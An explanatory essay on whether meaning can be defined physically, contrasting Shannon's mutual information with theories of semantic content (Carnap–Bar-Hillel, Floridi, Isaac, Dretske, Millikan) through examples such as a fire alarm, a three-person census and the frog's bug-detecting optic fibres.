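# Shannon information, semantic information, and whether meaning can be defined in physical terms

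## Shannon's measure of information and what it leaves out

Information theory is the mathematical study of how to measure information and how fast a channel, such as a telephone wire or radio band, can carry it. Claude Shannon founded the subject at Bell Telephone Laboratories with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Engineers use his measure to design codes and networks. Biologists and physicists use it too, because it applies to any two things whose states are correlated.

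In everyday use, "information" also covers what a message means. A telegram has a certain length and takes a certain time to send, but it also has a meaning, for instance that a ship has docked. That may be true or false, and it concerns the ship, not the telegraph wire. Philosophers call information that is about something, and so has content, semantic information. They call being about something "intentionality", which in this technical sense does not refer to doing things on purpose. The statistical kind of information that Shannon measured, which ignores meaning, is called Shannon information, though some authors prefer "syntactic information".

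Shannon information raises no great puzzle for physics, since it depends only on how often things happen and how often they happen together. The harder question is whether semantic information can also be explained in physical terms. Such an explanation could mention causes, probabilities, energy or a history of natural selection. It could not assume a reader who already understands the message, because that understanding is what needs explaining. In a later remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), Shannon said that a single concept of information could hardly be expected to cover every use of the theory.

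### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy is the average uncertainty about which of several possible states will occur. If the states have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has none. For a fixed number of states, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely. Shannon proved that his formula is the only one, up to the choice of unit, that meets three requirements: it varies continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely options, and it gives the same total when one choice is broken into two successive ones. He considered the formula's uses more important than this proof. In one of his examples, a source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. No code can average fewer binary digits per letter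 than the source's entropy, which here is 1.75 bits. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 reaches that limit, while a code with equal lengths uses 2 binary digits per letter.

Mutual information connects two variables. It is the number of bits of uncertainty about one that an observer loses, on average, by learning the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y),$$

where $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known.

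Suppose $X$ is whether a building is on fire and $Y$ is whether its alarm rings. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that fire and no fire are equally likely, and that the alarm is wrong 10% of the time in either case. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about $X$. If the alarm rings, the probability of fire becomes 0.9, which leaves $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits of uncertainty. Silence leaves the same amount, so the mutual information is about $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits.

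The alarm conveys so little information, despite being right nine times in ten, because the receiver doesn't know when it is wrong. Shannon illustrated this with a line that carries 1,000 equally likely binary digits per second and gets 1 in 100 wrong. The receiver's uncertainty about where the errors fall amounts to 81 bits per second, so the line transmits 919 bits of information per second. Subtracting the errors would give 990, but that method would also give 500 for a line whose output has no connection with its input, which does no better than tossing a coin at the receiving end.

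Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can produce:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

The alarm's mutual information is highest when fire and no fire are equally likely, so its capacity is the same 0.53 bits per use. In a building that is on fire on only 1% of the occasions considered, the mutual information drops to about 0.025 bits, though nothing inside the alarm has changed. Shannon proved that suitable coding can make errors as rare as one likes at rates up to the capacity $C$, and that no coding can do so at higher rates.

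### Two opposite alarms with the same number

Now rewire the alarm so that it rings when the original would have stayed silent, and the reverse. The probabilities of the four combinations change places:

| | Ring, fire | Ring, no fire | Silence, fire | Silence, no fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wiring | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Rewired | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The formula for mutual information adds up one term for each combination, and the same four terms appear in a different order, so the answer is again 0.53 bits. This is the right result, because someone who knows the wiring learns as much from one alarm as from the other. But a ring is a warning from the original alarm and an all-clear from the rewired one. Mutual information does not measure this difference in content, meaning what a ring indicates about the world or how its hearers should respond.

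It follows that mutual information does not distinguish false messages from true ones either. In the formula, a ring without a fire is just a less common combination of events. The rewired alarm is "wrong 90% of the time" only if a ring still stands for fire. Calling the original alarm wrong in 10% of cases relied on the same assumption, which is not part of the formula. Similarly, when a 0 is sent over Shannon's noisy line, a received 1 is an error only because the engineer intends a received 0 to stand for a transmitted 0.

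Nor does the measure have a direction. Shannon wrote the quantity in three equal forms:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X)-H(X|Y) = H(Y)-H(Y|X) = H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y),$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. The ring carries 0.53 bits about the fire, and the fire carries 0.53 bits about the ring. Nobody would say that a fire means that a bell is ringing. The measure is just as even-handed among causes: a plant's height can carry Shannon information about its soil as well as about its genes.

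### Why an engineer could ignore meaning

Shannon left meaning out deliberately. On his first page he remarked that messages often refer to things in the world, but he set that fact aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" because the designer of a telegraph system does not know which message a customer will choose. The system has to work for every message in the set, so its design depends on the size of the set and the probability of each message. In the four-letter code, for example, the designer can give A the shortest codeword by knowing that half of the letters will be As, without knowing what A stands for.

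The mathematician Warren Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, explained the theory to a wider public and sorted the problems of communication into three levels. The technical problem is how accurately a system transmits symbols, the semantic problem is how precisely the symbols convey the intended meaning, and the effectiveness problem is whether that meaning changes the receiver's conduct in the desired way. Shannon's theory applies in the first instance to the technical level, and Weaver warned that at this level "information must not be confused with meaning". He imagined a source that chooses freely between two messages, the whole text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". A single relay, open or closed, can signal the choice, so the situation involves 1 bit. Weaver thought it misleading even to say that either message conveys 1 bit,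 because the number measures the range of choice and, unlike meaning, is not a property of a particular message.

Weaver thought that Shannon's theory also bore on meaning. Meaning is conveyed through symbols, so any limit on the technical level also limits the other levels, and he suspected that the overlap went further. He proposed adding a "semantic receiver" and a source of "semantic noise" to Shannon's diagram of a communication system, and he hoped that the theory had cleared the way for "a real theory of meaning". His own contributions to such a theory were mostly analogies. He compared information and meaning to a pair of quantum variables where having more of one means having less of the other, and he admitted that this was only a "vague feeling".

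### Smoke, measles and the bell on a bus

Smoke means fire, and the word "fire" means fire, but "means" has a different sense in each case. The standard account of the difference comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which calls the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. Grice's example of natural meaning is "Those spots mean measles", and his example of nonnatural meaning is that three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full. If the patient does not have measles, the spots did not mean measles. But the rings still mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and it is not. Somebody also meant something by the rings, or should have, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. Finally, what the rings mean can be put in quotation marks, as "the bus is full", but what the spots mean cannot.

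The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts Shannon's theory on the natural side, as the study of correlations like the one between smoke and fire. It fits there only approximately, because correlations come in degrees, while natural meaning in Grice's sense is all or nothing. If damp grass smoked but never caught fire, the smoke did not mean fire, however often smoke and fire go together. Fred Dretske, who built a theory of content from Shannon's ideas, therefore required a probability of 1. An alarm has both kinds of meaning. Its ring is a natural sign of whatever set it off, and by convention it also means that there is a fire, which is why people can speak of a false alarm.

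Grice explained nonnatural meaning by intentions. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce some effect in an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the effect. Drawing Mr. X a picture of his wife with another man qualifies, because the picture persuades him only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something. Showing him a photograph of the same scene does not, because it would have persuaded him even if he had found it by accident. The account may well be right about people, but it does not settle whether meaning can be defined in physical terms. An intention is itself about something, so the account explains the content of words by the content of minds and leaves the content of minds unexplained.

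### Error, direction and use

The gaps in Shannon's measure have become tests for theories of semantic information, and the alarm is enough to show what each test demands.

Shannon's measure leaves out misrepresentation, which occurs when a state has a content that is false of the present situation. Philosophers usually treat the possibility of misrepresentation as the mark of having content at all. If a fire alarm's ring means fire, then a ring set off by burnt toast must also mean fire, and be false. This is hard to explain if content is based on correlation, because the ring correlates better with "fire or burnt toast" than with fire. If "fire or burnt toast" were its content, the ring set off by toast would be true. Nor can a signal's content simply be whatever is usually happening when it occurs. In the building where fire has a probability of 1%, eleven rings in twelve are false alarms,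 but the tenants are still right to take a ring to mean fire.

A theory also has to explain why the alarm's ring is about the fire and not the reverse. Causation gives the relation a direction, since the fire causes the ring, but the smoke and the current in the sensor cause it too. The theory still has to explain why the ring is about the fire rather than these other causes.

Mutual information also leaves out whether the system itself uses the signal. A tree's rings are correlated with its age, but the tree does nothing with them. In a sprinkler connected to an alarm, by contrast, the valve is what philosophers call a consumer, the part of a system that uses a signal to guide what it does next. To protect the building, the valve must open when the original alarm rings, or when the rewired alarm is silent. The consumer's behaviour therefore distinguishes two alarms that mutual information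 could not. But the sprinkler has nothing at stake, while its owners do, so the ring's content may come from them. A physical account of meaning would ideally identify a system that uses signals on its own behalf.

### The case that content was there all along

Most philosophers have accepted Shannon's remark that meaning is irrelevant to the engineering problem, and have looked for a supplement to his theory. Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, is one of a few who think this was a mistake. He argues that they misread Shannon, whose remark concerned the messages that go into the system, not the signals that travel through it. Suppose a sender reports coin tosses with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. It does not matter to the engineer whether the tosses mean anything, but the signal 101 stands for heads, tails, heads, and that is how the receiver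 can reproduce the sequence. Engineers say that codewords "represent" messages, and Mann points out that their theorems make little sense unless codewords do this.

This seems a fair reading of Shannon's text, but it does not make content part of the measure. Swapping the code so that 1 stands for tails leaves the mutual information unchanged, but 101 now stands for tails, heads, tails. According to Mann, content comes from the code together with the job that sender and receiver were built to do. He agrees that mutual information alone cannot distinguish signals from other correlated things.

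Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, makes the bolder claim that the probabilities themselves supply a kind of content. He traces the idea to Alan Turing's wartime work at Bletchley Park, where codebreakers used the logarithms of probabilities to weigh evidence about the settings of the German Enigma machine. For them, what a string of symbols signified was the whole point. On this approach the information that an event $e$ carries about another event $w$ is

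$$\log_2 \frac{P(w|e)}{P(w)},$$

which is positive if $e$ makes $w$ more likely and negative if it makes $w$ less likely. Isaac identifies the content of $e$ with the full list of these numbers, one for each event that $e$ might bear on. Smoke gets a large positive number for fire, and others for danger and low visibility. For a thunderstorm the number may be well below zero. Two signs with similar lists, such as dark clouds and low air pressure, are close to being synonyms.

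The proposal handles the alarm example well. With the original wiring and even odds, a ring scores +0.85 for fire and −2.32 for no fire, and rewiring the alarm swaps the two scores. Mutual information averages such scores over all the combinations, which is why it was the same for both alarms. In the building where fires are rare, a ring scores about +3.1 for fire and −0.1 for no fire, so the list still links the ring to fire. This improves on defining the ring's meaning as "whatever is usually going on", which would give no fire here because most rings are false alarms.

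The direction of meaning is harder to explain, because each number in the list is as symmetrical as mutual information. The score of a ring for fire equals the score of fire for a ring. Isaac replies that a ring means a change in probabilities, and that a change in probabilities does not mean a ring. That is true, but fire also has a list, with a positive entry for ringing. Isaac accepts this and counts it as a merit. On his view the world is full of correlations, and which event is the sign depends on the organism and what matters to its survival. One event becomes a sign of another only when an organism detects the first and cares about the second. The roles can reverse. Someone who sees flames through the window of a fire door, for example, may take the fire as a sign of smoke and cover their face before going in.

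Isaac also has some experimental support. In 2007 John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy counted which words occur near which others in a large body of text, turned the counts into lists of numbers in several ways, and tested the results on tasks such as the synonym questions from an English examination for foreign learners. Isaac's list with every negative number replaced by zero performed best. The unmodified list performed worst, which Isaac attributes to a shortage of text, because a pair of words that happens to be missing from the sample gets a huge negative score. The modified list is impressive at capturing similarity between words, but Isaac stresses that these lists capture what words convey about one another, not about the world.

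Isaac takes an unusual position on error. He argues that when damp grass smoulders without catching fire, the smoke conveys that fire has become more likely, which is true. His account therefore does not need Dretske's perfect correlations. The drawback is that a false alarm never conveys anything false, provided the statistics hold steady. Shannon's theory assumes that long-run frequencies settle down to fixed underlying probabilities. Isaac suggests that error can arise when those probabilities drift, because a signal whose content reflects the old ones may misrepresent the new situation. He leaves the development of this idea to future research.

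Drift does not seem to be enough. A factory might wire an alarm backwards by mistake, so that from its first day it mostly rings when there is no fire. Its statistics are stable. By Isaac's method, a ring means that fire is unlikely, and the alarm is a good one. Its owners would say that a ring means fire and that the alarm is nearly always wrong, because they bought it to warn them of fires. Isaac can consistently answer that he set out to explain only natural meaning and that the owners are talking about the other kind. But this answer concedes that the kind of meaning that can be false depends on what a signal is for.

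Martínez (2018) concedes less in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, writing that "Shannon's theory of information is the only one we need." The title refers to rate-distortion theory, a later part of information theory used to find the fewest bits that will keep a message's distortion below a given level. To use it, one must first specify how bad each kind of mistake is. For a fire alarm, missing a fire is much worse than ringing because of burnt toast, but this can't be worked out from the probabilities of rings and fires.

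## What a sentence says, measured in a small logical language

Meaning is easier to handle in an artificial language, where a logician can specify what every word stands for. Four years after Shannon's paper, the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) used such languages to build the first detailed theory of semantic information, in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*. They complained that people often drew conclusions about meaning from Shannon's theory, which was not meant to cover it, and they wanted a measure that dealt with meaning explicitly. Their main idea was that a sentence carries more information the more possibilities it rules out. For example, a forecast of rain tomorrow afternoon carries more information than a forecast of rain at some point this week.

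### A census of three people

Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c, which records only whether each person is male or female and young or old. Its language has names for the three people, words for the properties, and connectives such as "not", "and" and "or". A state description is a sentence that fully describes the community in this language, such as "a is young and female, b is young and male, and c is old and female". Each person can be one of four kinds, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 state descriptions, and exactly one of them is true.

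Carnap and Bar-Hillel in effect identified the content of a sentence with the set of state descriptions it rules out. "a is young" rules out the 32 state descriptions in which a is old, and "a is old" rules out the other 32. The two sentences therefore differ in content, even though they rule out the same number of state descriptions. Mutual information measures only an amount, so it could not distinguish the original fire alarm from the rewired one.

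To measure the amount, they gave every state description a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The measure $m(s)$ of a sentence $s$ is the total weight of the state descriptions in which it is true. They understood $m(s)$ as a logical probability, meaning how probable the sentence is before any evidence comes in, and not as how often anybody utters it. From it they defined two measures of information:

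$$\text{cont}(s) = 1 - m(s), \qquad \text{inf}(s) = -\log_2 m(s).$$

The first is the total weight of the possibilities the sentence rules out. The second is in bits and has the same form as the quantity Shannon averaged to get entropy. If every state description has a weight of 1/64, the results are as follows.

| Sentence | State descriptions in which it is true | m | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
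| a is young or not young (a tautology) | 64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a is young | 32 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a is young and female | 16 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| A complete state description | 1 | 1/64 | 63/64 | 6 |
| a is young and not young (a contradiction) | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel kept both measures because each fits an intuition that the other violates. Suppose a census-taker hears "a is young" and then "a is female". By cont, the first report has a value of 1/2 and the second adds only 1/4, because both rule out the 16 state descriptions in which a is old and male, and cont counts those only once. By inf, each report carries 1 bit, which also seems right, since a's age doesn't help predict a's sex. But inf also allows two sentences to carry more together than the sum of their separate amounts. If one sentence narrows 64 possibilities to 32, and another narrows them to a different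 32 with only one in common, each carries 1 bit but the pair carries 6.

The amounts also depend on the weights, which the meanings of the words do not determine. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought equal weights, the obvious choice, were unacceptable for science because they make it impossible to learn from experience. With equal weights, the probability that c is male stays at 1/2 even if a and b turn out to be male. They gave special attention to an alternative that divides the weight equally among the 20 possible headcounts (how many people there are of each kind, ignoring who is who), then divides each share equally among the state descriptions that fit. On this scheme, if a and b turn out to be male, the probability that c is male rises to 2/3, and the news that c is male carries 0.58 bits instead of 1.

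Shannon's formulas reappear when one averages inf over the possible answers to a question. In another of their examples, Jones has a 1/4 chance of being bright, a 1/2 chance of being average and a 1/4 chance of being dull. Finding out which he is would yield 1.5 bits on average, whereas a certain intelligence test would yield only 0.25 bits. The second figure comes from the formula for mutual information, with logical probabilities in place of frequencies, and they proved that this version has the same symmetry.

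### The contradiction at the bottom of the table

The contradiction in the last row has troubled readers ever since. It rules out all 64 state descriptions, so it has the highest possible score on both measures, yet nobody could learn a's age from being told that a is young and not young. The philosopher Luciano Floridi named this the Bar-Hillel-Carnap paradox in his 2004 paper *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*. He wrote that, under the theory, "A triangle has four sides" has more content than "the earth has only one moon".

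The result follows because Carnap and Bar-Hillel required, before they defined any measure, that a sentence carry all the information of any sentence it implies. For instance, "a is young and female" must carry at least as much information as "a is young". In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so it must carry the information of all of them. They also described a series of 64 messages, each ruling out one state description. The first adds only 0.02 bits. The 63rd decides between the last two possibilities, which adds 1 bit and completes the description of the community. The 64th would rule out the only possibility left, and inf would become infinite.

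Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this consequence. They did not intend semantic information to imply truth, so a false sentence could be highly informative in their sense. They wrote of the extreme case, "A self-contradictory sentence asserts too much; it is too informative to be true." This is a fair answer if the theory measures how much a speaker is committed to. A contract with many clauses binds its signatories to more than a contract with few, even if nobody could keep all the clauses at once. The answer is less convincing if the theory measures how much a hearer learns, a reading they also encouraged. They compared semantic information to the physicist's ideal gas, describing it as what a sentence would convey to an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics. Such a receiver learns nothing from "17 × 19 = 323", so that sentence scores zero, although they allowed that real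 people might learn something from it. But they also noted that an ideal receiver would never accept a contradiction, which means that such a receiver would learn nothing from one either.

### Must information be true?

Floridi traced the paradox to the decision to let false sentences count as information. In his view, false information is not information at all, just as a false policeman is not a policeman. He therefore compared each sentence with the actual situation instead of weighing it against every possible one. A number $\theta$ between −1 and 1 gives the sentence's distance from that situation, and its degree of informativeness is

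$$\iota = 1 - \theta^2 .$$

A true and completely precise description has $\theta = 0$. For a vaguer truth, $\theta$ is the fraction of possible situations in which the sentence is true, so a tautology has $\theta = 1$. For a false description that covers all six facts in the census, $\theta$ is minus the fraction of those facts it gets wrong. A contradiction has $\theta = -1$ by stipulation. Suppose that $a$ really is young and female.

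| Sentence | θ | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| The correct state description | 0 | 1 |
| a is young and female | 1/4 | 0.94 |
| a is young | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| A tautology | 1 | 0 |
| A state description with one error in six | −1/6 | 0.97 |
| A contradiction | −1 | 0 |

The contradiction now scores zero, which matches common sense. But the description with one error scores higher than the true sentence "a is young and female", although by Floridi's definition only the true sentence is information. These claims are consistent because he distinguishes being informative from being information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the distinction with the example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "201 people will attend" is false, but it is more useful to the caterer than the true statement that between 100 and 200 will.

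Floridi wanted the first departures from accuracy to lower the score most, but under his formula the first error in a state description lowers it by 0.03 and the sixth lowers it by 0.31. He gets the pattern he wanted only from a further measure, based on the area under the curve. A state description that is wrong on all six items has $\theta = -1$, a value that one of his conditions reserves for contradictions. Yet someone who knew that every item was wrong could reverse them all and get a fully accurate description, just as a tenant who knows the wiring can learn from the rewired alarm.

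We can avoid the paradox without accepting the truth requirement. Floridi himself mentions theorists who exclude contradictions from the start or assign them a value of zero. He also proposes keeping cont as a measure of data, but only for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. That restriction alone would remove the paradox, even if false sentences still counted as information.

Critics of the requirement add that people speak of false information in a file without apparent contradiction, and that "true information" does not sound redundant. Some philosophers have replaced truth with truthlikeness, or closeness to the complete truth about some subject. The encyclopedia cites Frické, who argued in 1997 that a false sentence can then carry more information than its true negation. For the caterer, the false sentence "201 people will attend" is more useful than the true sentence "the number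 attending will not be 201". Adriaans, in *A critical analysis of Floridi's theory of semantic information* (2010), rejects the whole project, arguing that modern information theory can reconstruct truth, knowledge and meaning without a separate concept of semantic information.

This dispute is largely about what to call "information". Whatever its outcome, requiring information to be true cannot explain where a sentence's content comes from, because a person must know what the sentence means before checking whether it is true.

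### Meanings supplied in advance

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory allows for misrepresentation. If a is old, "a is young" is false but still rules out the same 32 state descriptions. As they stated at the outset, however, the theory assumes a language whose words already stand for things, and it can allow for misrepresentation because of that assumption. In the census, "Y" stands for being young only because they chose that meaning. Had they used "Y" for being old, every number in the first table would be the same, since they required the weights to treat each property and its opposite alike. Floridi relies on the same kind of choice. In *Philosophical Conceptions of Information* (2009), he starts from a definition of information as well-formed, meaningful data, where the meanings are those of whatever code or language one has selected.

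The theory does not extend easily to things that are not sentences. Carnap and Bar-Hillel suggested that, instead of the information carried by sound waves, one could speak of the information in a sentence reporting them. For a fire alarm, the sentence would be "The alarm has rung". That sentence is about the alarm, and it gives information about the fire only through the probabilities that connect ringing with fire. The theory therefore relies on correlation where it needs to explain content. A physical account needs something in nature, such as a history of selection or a need to survive, to replace the logician's stipulation of meaning.

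Engineers have recently revived the subject because they hope to save bandwidth by transmitting only what affects a message's meaning. Xu (2026), in *Semantic Channel Theory*, considers a sender and receiver who share a logical language and rules of proof. If the sender's database records that Ann is Bob's mother, that Bob is Carl's father and that Ann is Carl's grandmother, the sender can omit the third fact because the receiver can deduce it from the first two. The minimum length of a transmission depends on the facts that cannot be deduced from the others. Xu also describes work by Niu and Zhang that saves capacity by treating synonymous messages as interchangeable. Both methods are useful, but Xu's starts with a fixed logical language and theirs with a list of synonyms. Xu also proves that some content can be lost over a noiseless channel when the sender and receiver have different vocabularies.

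Lu (2025), in *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications*, comes closer to an escape. He represents the meaning of a label $y$ by a truth function $T(y|x)$, which gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the label is true of each state $x$. A vague word like "elderly" can be partly true of someone aged 60. The information that the label conveys about an actual state is

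$$I = \log_2 \frac{T(y|x)}{T(y)},$$

where $T(y)$ is the average truth of the label over all states, weighted by how often they occur. This equals Carnap and Bar-Hillel's inf minus a penalty for inaccuracy. Lu's objection to their theory is that it gives correct and incorrect hypotheses the same credit, and his objection to Floridi's is that it fails to give false predictions a negative score.

A computer can fit Lu's truth functions to a record of how people use a label, so nobody has to stipulate them. It divides the label's frequency in each state by the highest of these frequencies. For the original fire alarm, this makes a ring fully true of a fire and 1/9 true of no fire. Fitting the truth function this way turns Lu's formula into Isaac's, so at even odds the ring gets the same scores as it did by Isaac's method. The alarm that a factory wired backwards by mistake therefore counts as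 a good one by Lu's method too.

The method can recover the meaning of a word like "elderly" from a record of how people use it, but only because those people already meant something by it. Lu does not claim otherwise, and writes that in ordinary communication the semantic channel (his name for a set of truth functions) "already exists in the brain or knowledge of the sender and the receiver".

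## How a frog's eye represents a fly

The frog is a better test than an artificial language of whether content has a physical explanation, because nobody chose a meaning for the signals in a frog's optic nerve. If those signals have content, it must come from nature. Philosophers have argued about the frog for decades, and much of the argument goes back to an experiment that Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) described in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*.

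### Fibres that respond to small dark objects

A frog hunts by sight, but it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move. It will also leap at almost any small thing that moves like an insect, including a dangled scrap of meat. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the frog's retina with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues wanted to try things that a frog might eat or flee from, along with geometrical shapes. They laid each frog on a cork platform, a position in which frogs keep still, and set an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across in front of its eye. Small magnets held objects to the hemisphere's inner surface, and a larger magnet outside moved them. An electrode recorded impulses from single fibres of the optic nerve, which runs from the retina to the brain.

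Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. One group responded to any sharp edge, one only to moving edges, and one to a dimming of the light. The team considered the remaining group, which they named convexity detectors, the most remarkable. A convexity detector fired when a dark object about 3° wide or less (roughly two fingers at arm's length) entered its part of the visual field. If the object stopped there, the fibre kept firing, but a tenth of a second of darkness silenced it. The straight edge of a large dark square had no effect, although a corner of the same square did. Objects lighter than their background had almost no effect.

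In the best-known test, the experimenters waved a colour photograph seven inches from the frog's eye. The photograph showed flowers and grass from a frog's point of view, and the fibre did not respond to it. They then used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the photograph, and the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibre did not respond. They wrote that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

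The experiment shows what makes the fibres fire, but does not settle whether the firing means that a bug is present. Shannon's measure cannot settle this either, because the firing has mutual information with bugs, dark specks and patterns of light on the retina. Lettvin and colleagues adopted the convention that a fibre measures whatever quality excites it most. By that standard, a black disc on a magnet counts as much as a fly does. They also recorded no snapping, because their frogs lay still. A forthcoming philosophy paper, *What really lives in the swamp?*, notes that the link between these fibres and catching prey was an assumption, and that later research has found the relationship to be more complicated. Philosophers usually discuss a simplified frog in which one kind of signal sets off the snap.

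### Why Dretske's signals cannot be false

Fred Dretske set out to build content from correlation in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). By his definition, a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose you know that a coin is under one of two cups. Finding the first cup empty then gives you the information that the coin is under the second. It would not give this information to somebody who thought that there might be no coin.

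Dretske required a probability of 1 because, with a lower threshold, a signal could carry two pieces of information separately without carrying them together. If 0.9 were enough, for example, a signal could make it 0.9 probable that an object is an insect and 0.9 probable that it is within reach, but only 0.81 probable that it is both. His definition also mentions knowledge, which is a difficulty for a physical theory because knowledge already has content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a modified definition therefore replaces the mention of knowledge with the assumption that certain background conditions hold.

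If nine out of ten things that make the frog's fibre fire in a certain pond are insects and the tenth is a drifting seed, the probability of an insect given the signal is 0.9. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so the signal never carries the information that an insect is present, even when one is. It does carry the information that there is an insect or a seed, which is true every time the fibre fires. A signal can't carry false information, because if the probability of $F$ given the signal is 1, then $F$ is the case. Dretske's information is natural meaning in Grice's sense, in which spots mean measles only if the patient has measles.

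To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a concept gets its content during a learning period. A teacher shows a child robins in good light and corrects the child's mistakes, until some internal state occurs only when the child has the information that a bird is a robin. This fixes the state's meaning, so if another kind of bird triggers it in poor light years later, the state is false.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning a concept from using it. His more damaging objection was that whether a state carries information depends on what would have triggered it as well as on what did. If a similar enough bird had turned up during the lessons, it would have triggered the state too. So the state was already correlated with "robin or similar bird", and that content is true of the bird seen later.

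The frog adds a further difficulty, because nobody teaches it. If error required a learning period, signals in fibres like the frog's could never be false. Lettvin and colleagues thought that the fibres' selectivity was "genetically built in". When they cut the optic nerve in several frogs and waited about three months, the fibres grew back to their old regions of the brain, in the same four layers.

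Fodor's wider point is known as the disjunction problem, and the fire alarm set off by burnt toast was an example. If a state means whatever causes it, then anything that seems to trigger it by mistake is part of what it means, and so isn't a mistake. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that the nearer causes of a state raise a similar question, since a dog affects the brain only through reflected light and an image on the retina.

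Measuring the correlation more precisely would not help, as the rewired alarm showed. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a human example. A person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches to the wrong side for an object, even though their eyes still receive as much information about its position.

### Error as a failure of function

Dretske suggested a better approach in 1986, in which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. This allows for error because a thing can fail to perform its function. Theories on which a state's content depends on its function are called teleosemantic.

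A physical theory of content can't use functions that depend on a designer's intentions, so most of these theories take functions from evolution. In Karen Neander's 1991 definition, which is typical, an organ's function is roughly whatever organs of its type did that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce and so caused natural selection to favour the organ. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer do so. To say it is "supposed to" secrete melatonin is to describe its evolutionary past, and the definition uses only causes, inheritance and reproduction.

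An older version of the same article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why selection has to be part of the definition. The philosopher Larry Wright had proposed that a thing's function is any effect of it that explains why it is there. If a man grips an electrified pole, his grip lets current run through him, and the current keeps him from letting go. On Wright's proposal, the function of the grip is therefore to conduct electricity.

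However, selection does not always single out one content, as Dretske's own example shows. Certain ocean bacteria that thrive only without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and direct them down to oxygen-free sediment. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, they seem to misrepresent in this case. They are still correct if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, because the magnets indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the direction of the field.

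Dretske responded by restricting definite content to creatures that can learn new ways of detecting the same distant thing, because no fixed list of nearer causes would cover all the ways they could learn. This restriction would again exclude the frog's inborn detectors, and he later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

Ruth Millikan, in a theory first published in 1984, focuses instead on how the animal uses the signal. She holds that every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and that selection or learning has fitted the two to work together. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue.

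On Millikan's theory, the signal's content depends on the function of its consumer, the machinery that makes the frog snap. Frogs still have this machinery because snapping got their ancestors food, so its function is to provide food. For those ancestral snaps to succeed, the signal had to correspond to food at the place and time it occurred. The theory therefore holds that the signal means there is frog food there now.

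The place and time matter because Millikan requires a signal to belong to a system in which changes to the signal match changes in what it represents. In a honeybee's dance, for instance, the length of one movement varies with the distance to the nectar. Signals in the frog's brain could meet this requirement, because Lettvin and colleagues found that the fibres, which run in a jumble through the nerve, spread out at the far end into an orderly map of the retina. Where a signal arrives in the brain therefore corresponds to where the object is.

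When a frog snaps at a drifting seed, the theory counts its signal as false, because the signal's content comes from earlier occasions on which food was present. The signal need not have been reliable on those earlier occasions. If a snap takes little energy and a fly provides a lot, a signal that was right one time in five might still have kept the frog's ancestors alive. For the same reason, a ring can mean fire in a building where eleven rings in twelve are false alarms, although the alarm's function comes from the people who installed it. The theory also distinguishes a signal from its reverse. If a frog's fibre fell silent for insects and the frog snapped in response, the silence would mean food, even though the mutual information would be the same.

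Critics have asked where the list of conditions for success ends. Snapping also required oxygen and gravity, but these are present whether or not the fibre fires, so Millikan's defenders can exclude them. Other conditions are harder to exclude, since a frog would not have benefited from an infected fly, or from a healthy one with a crow nearby. Neander objected that the content would have to become something like "food that is not infected, with no crow about". Millikan answered that the visual system would need the function of producing signals that match all these conditions, and the light reaching the eye carries no information about infections or crows. But if most flies are healthy, a dark speck is nearly as good a sign of uninfected food as it is of food, so it is hard for this answer to exclude "uninfected" without also excluding "food".

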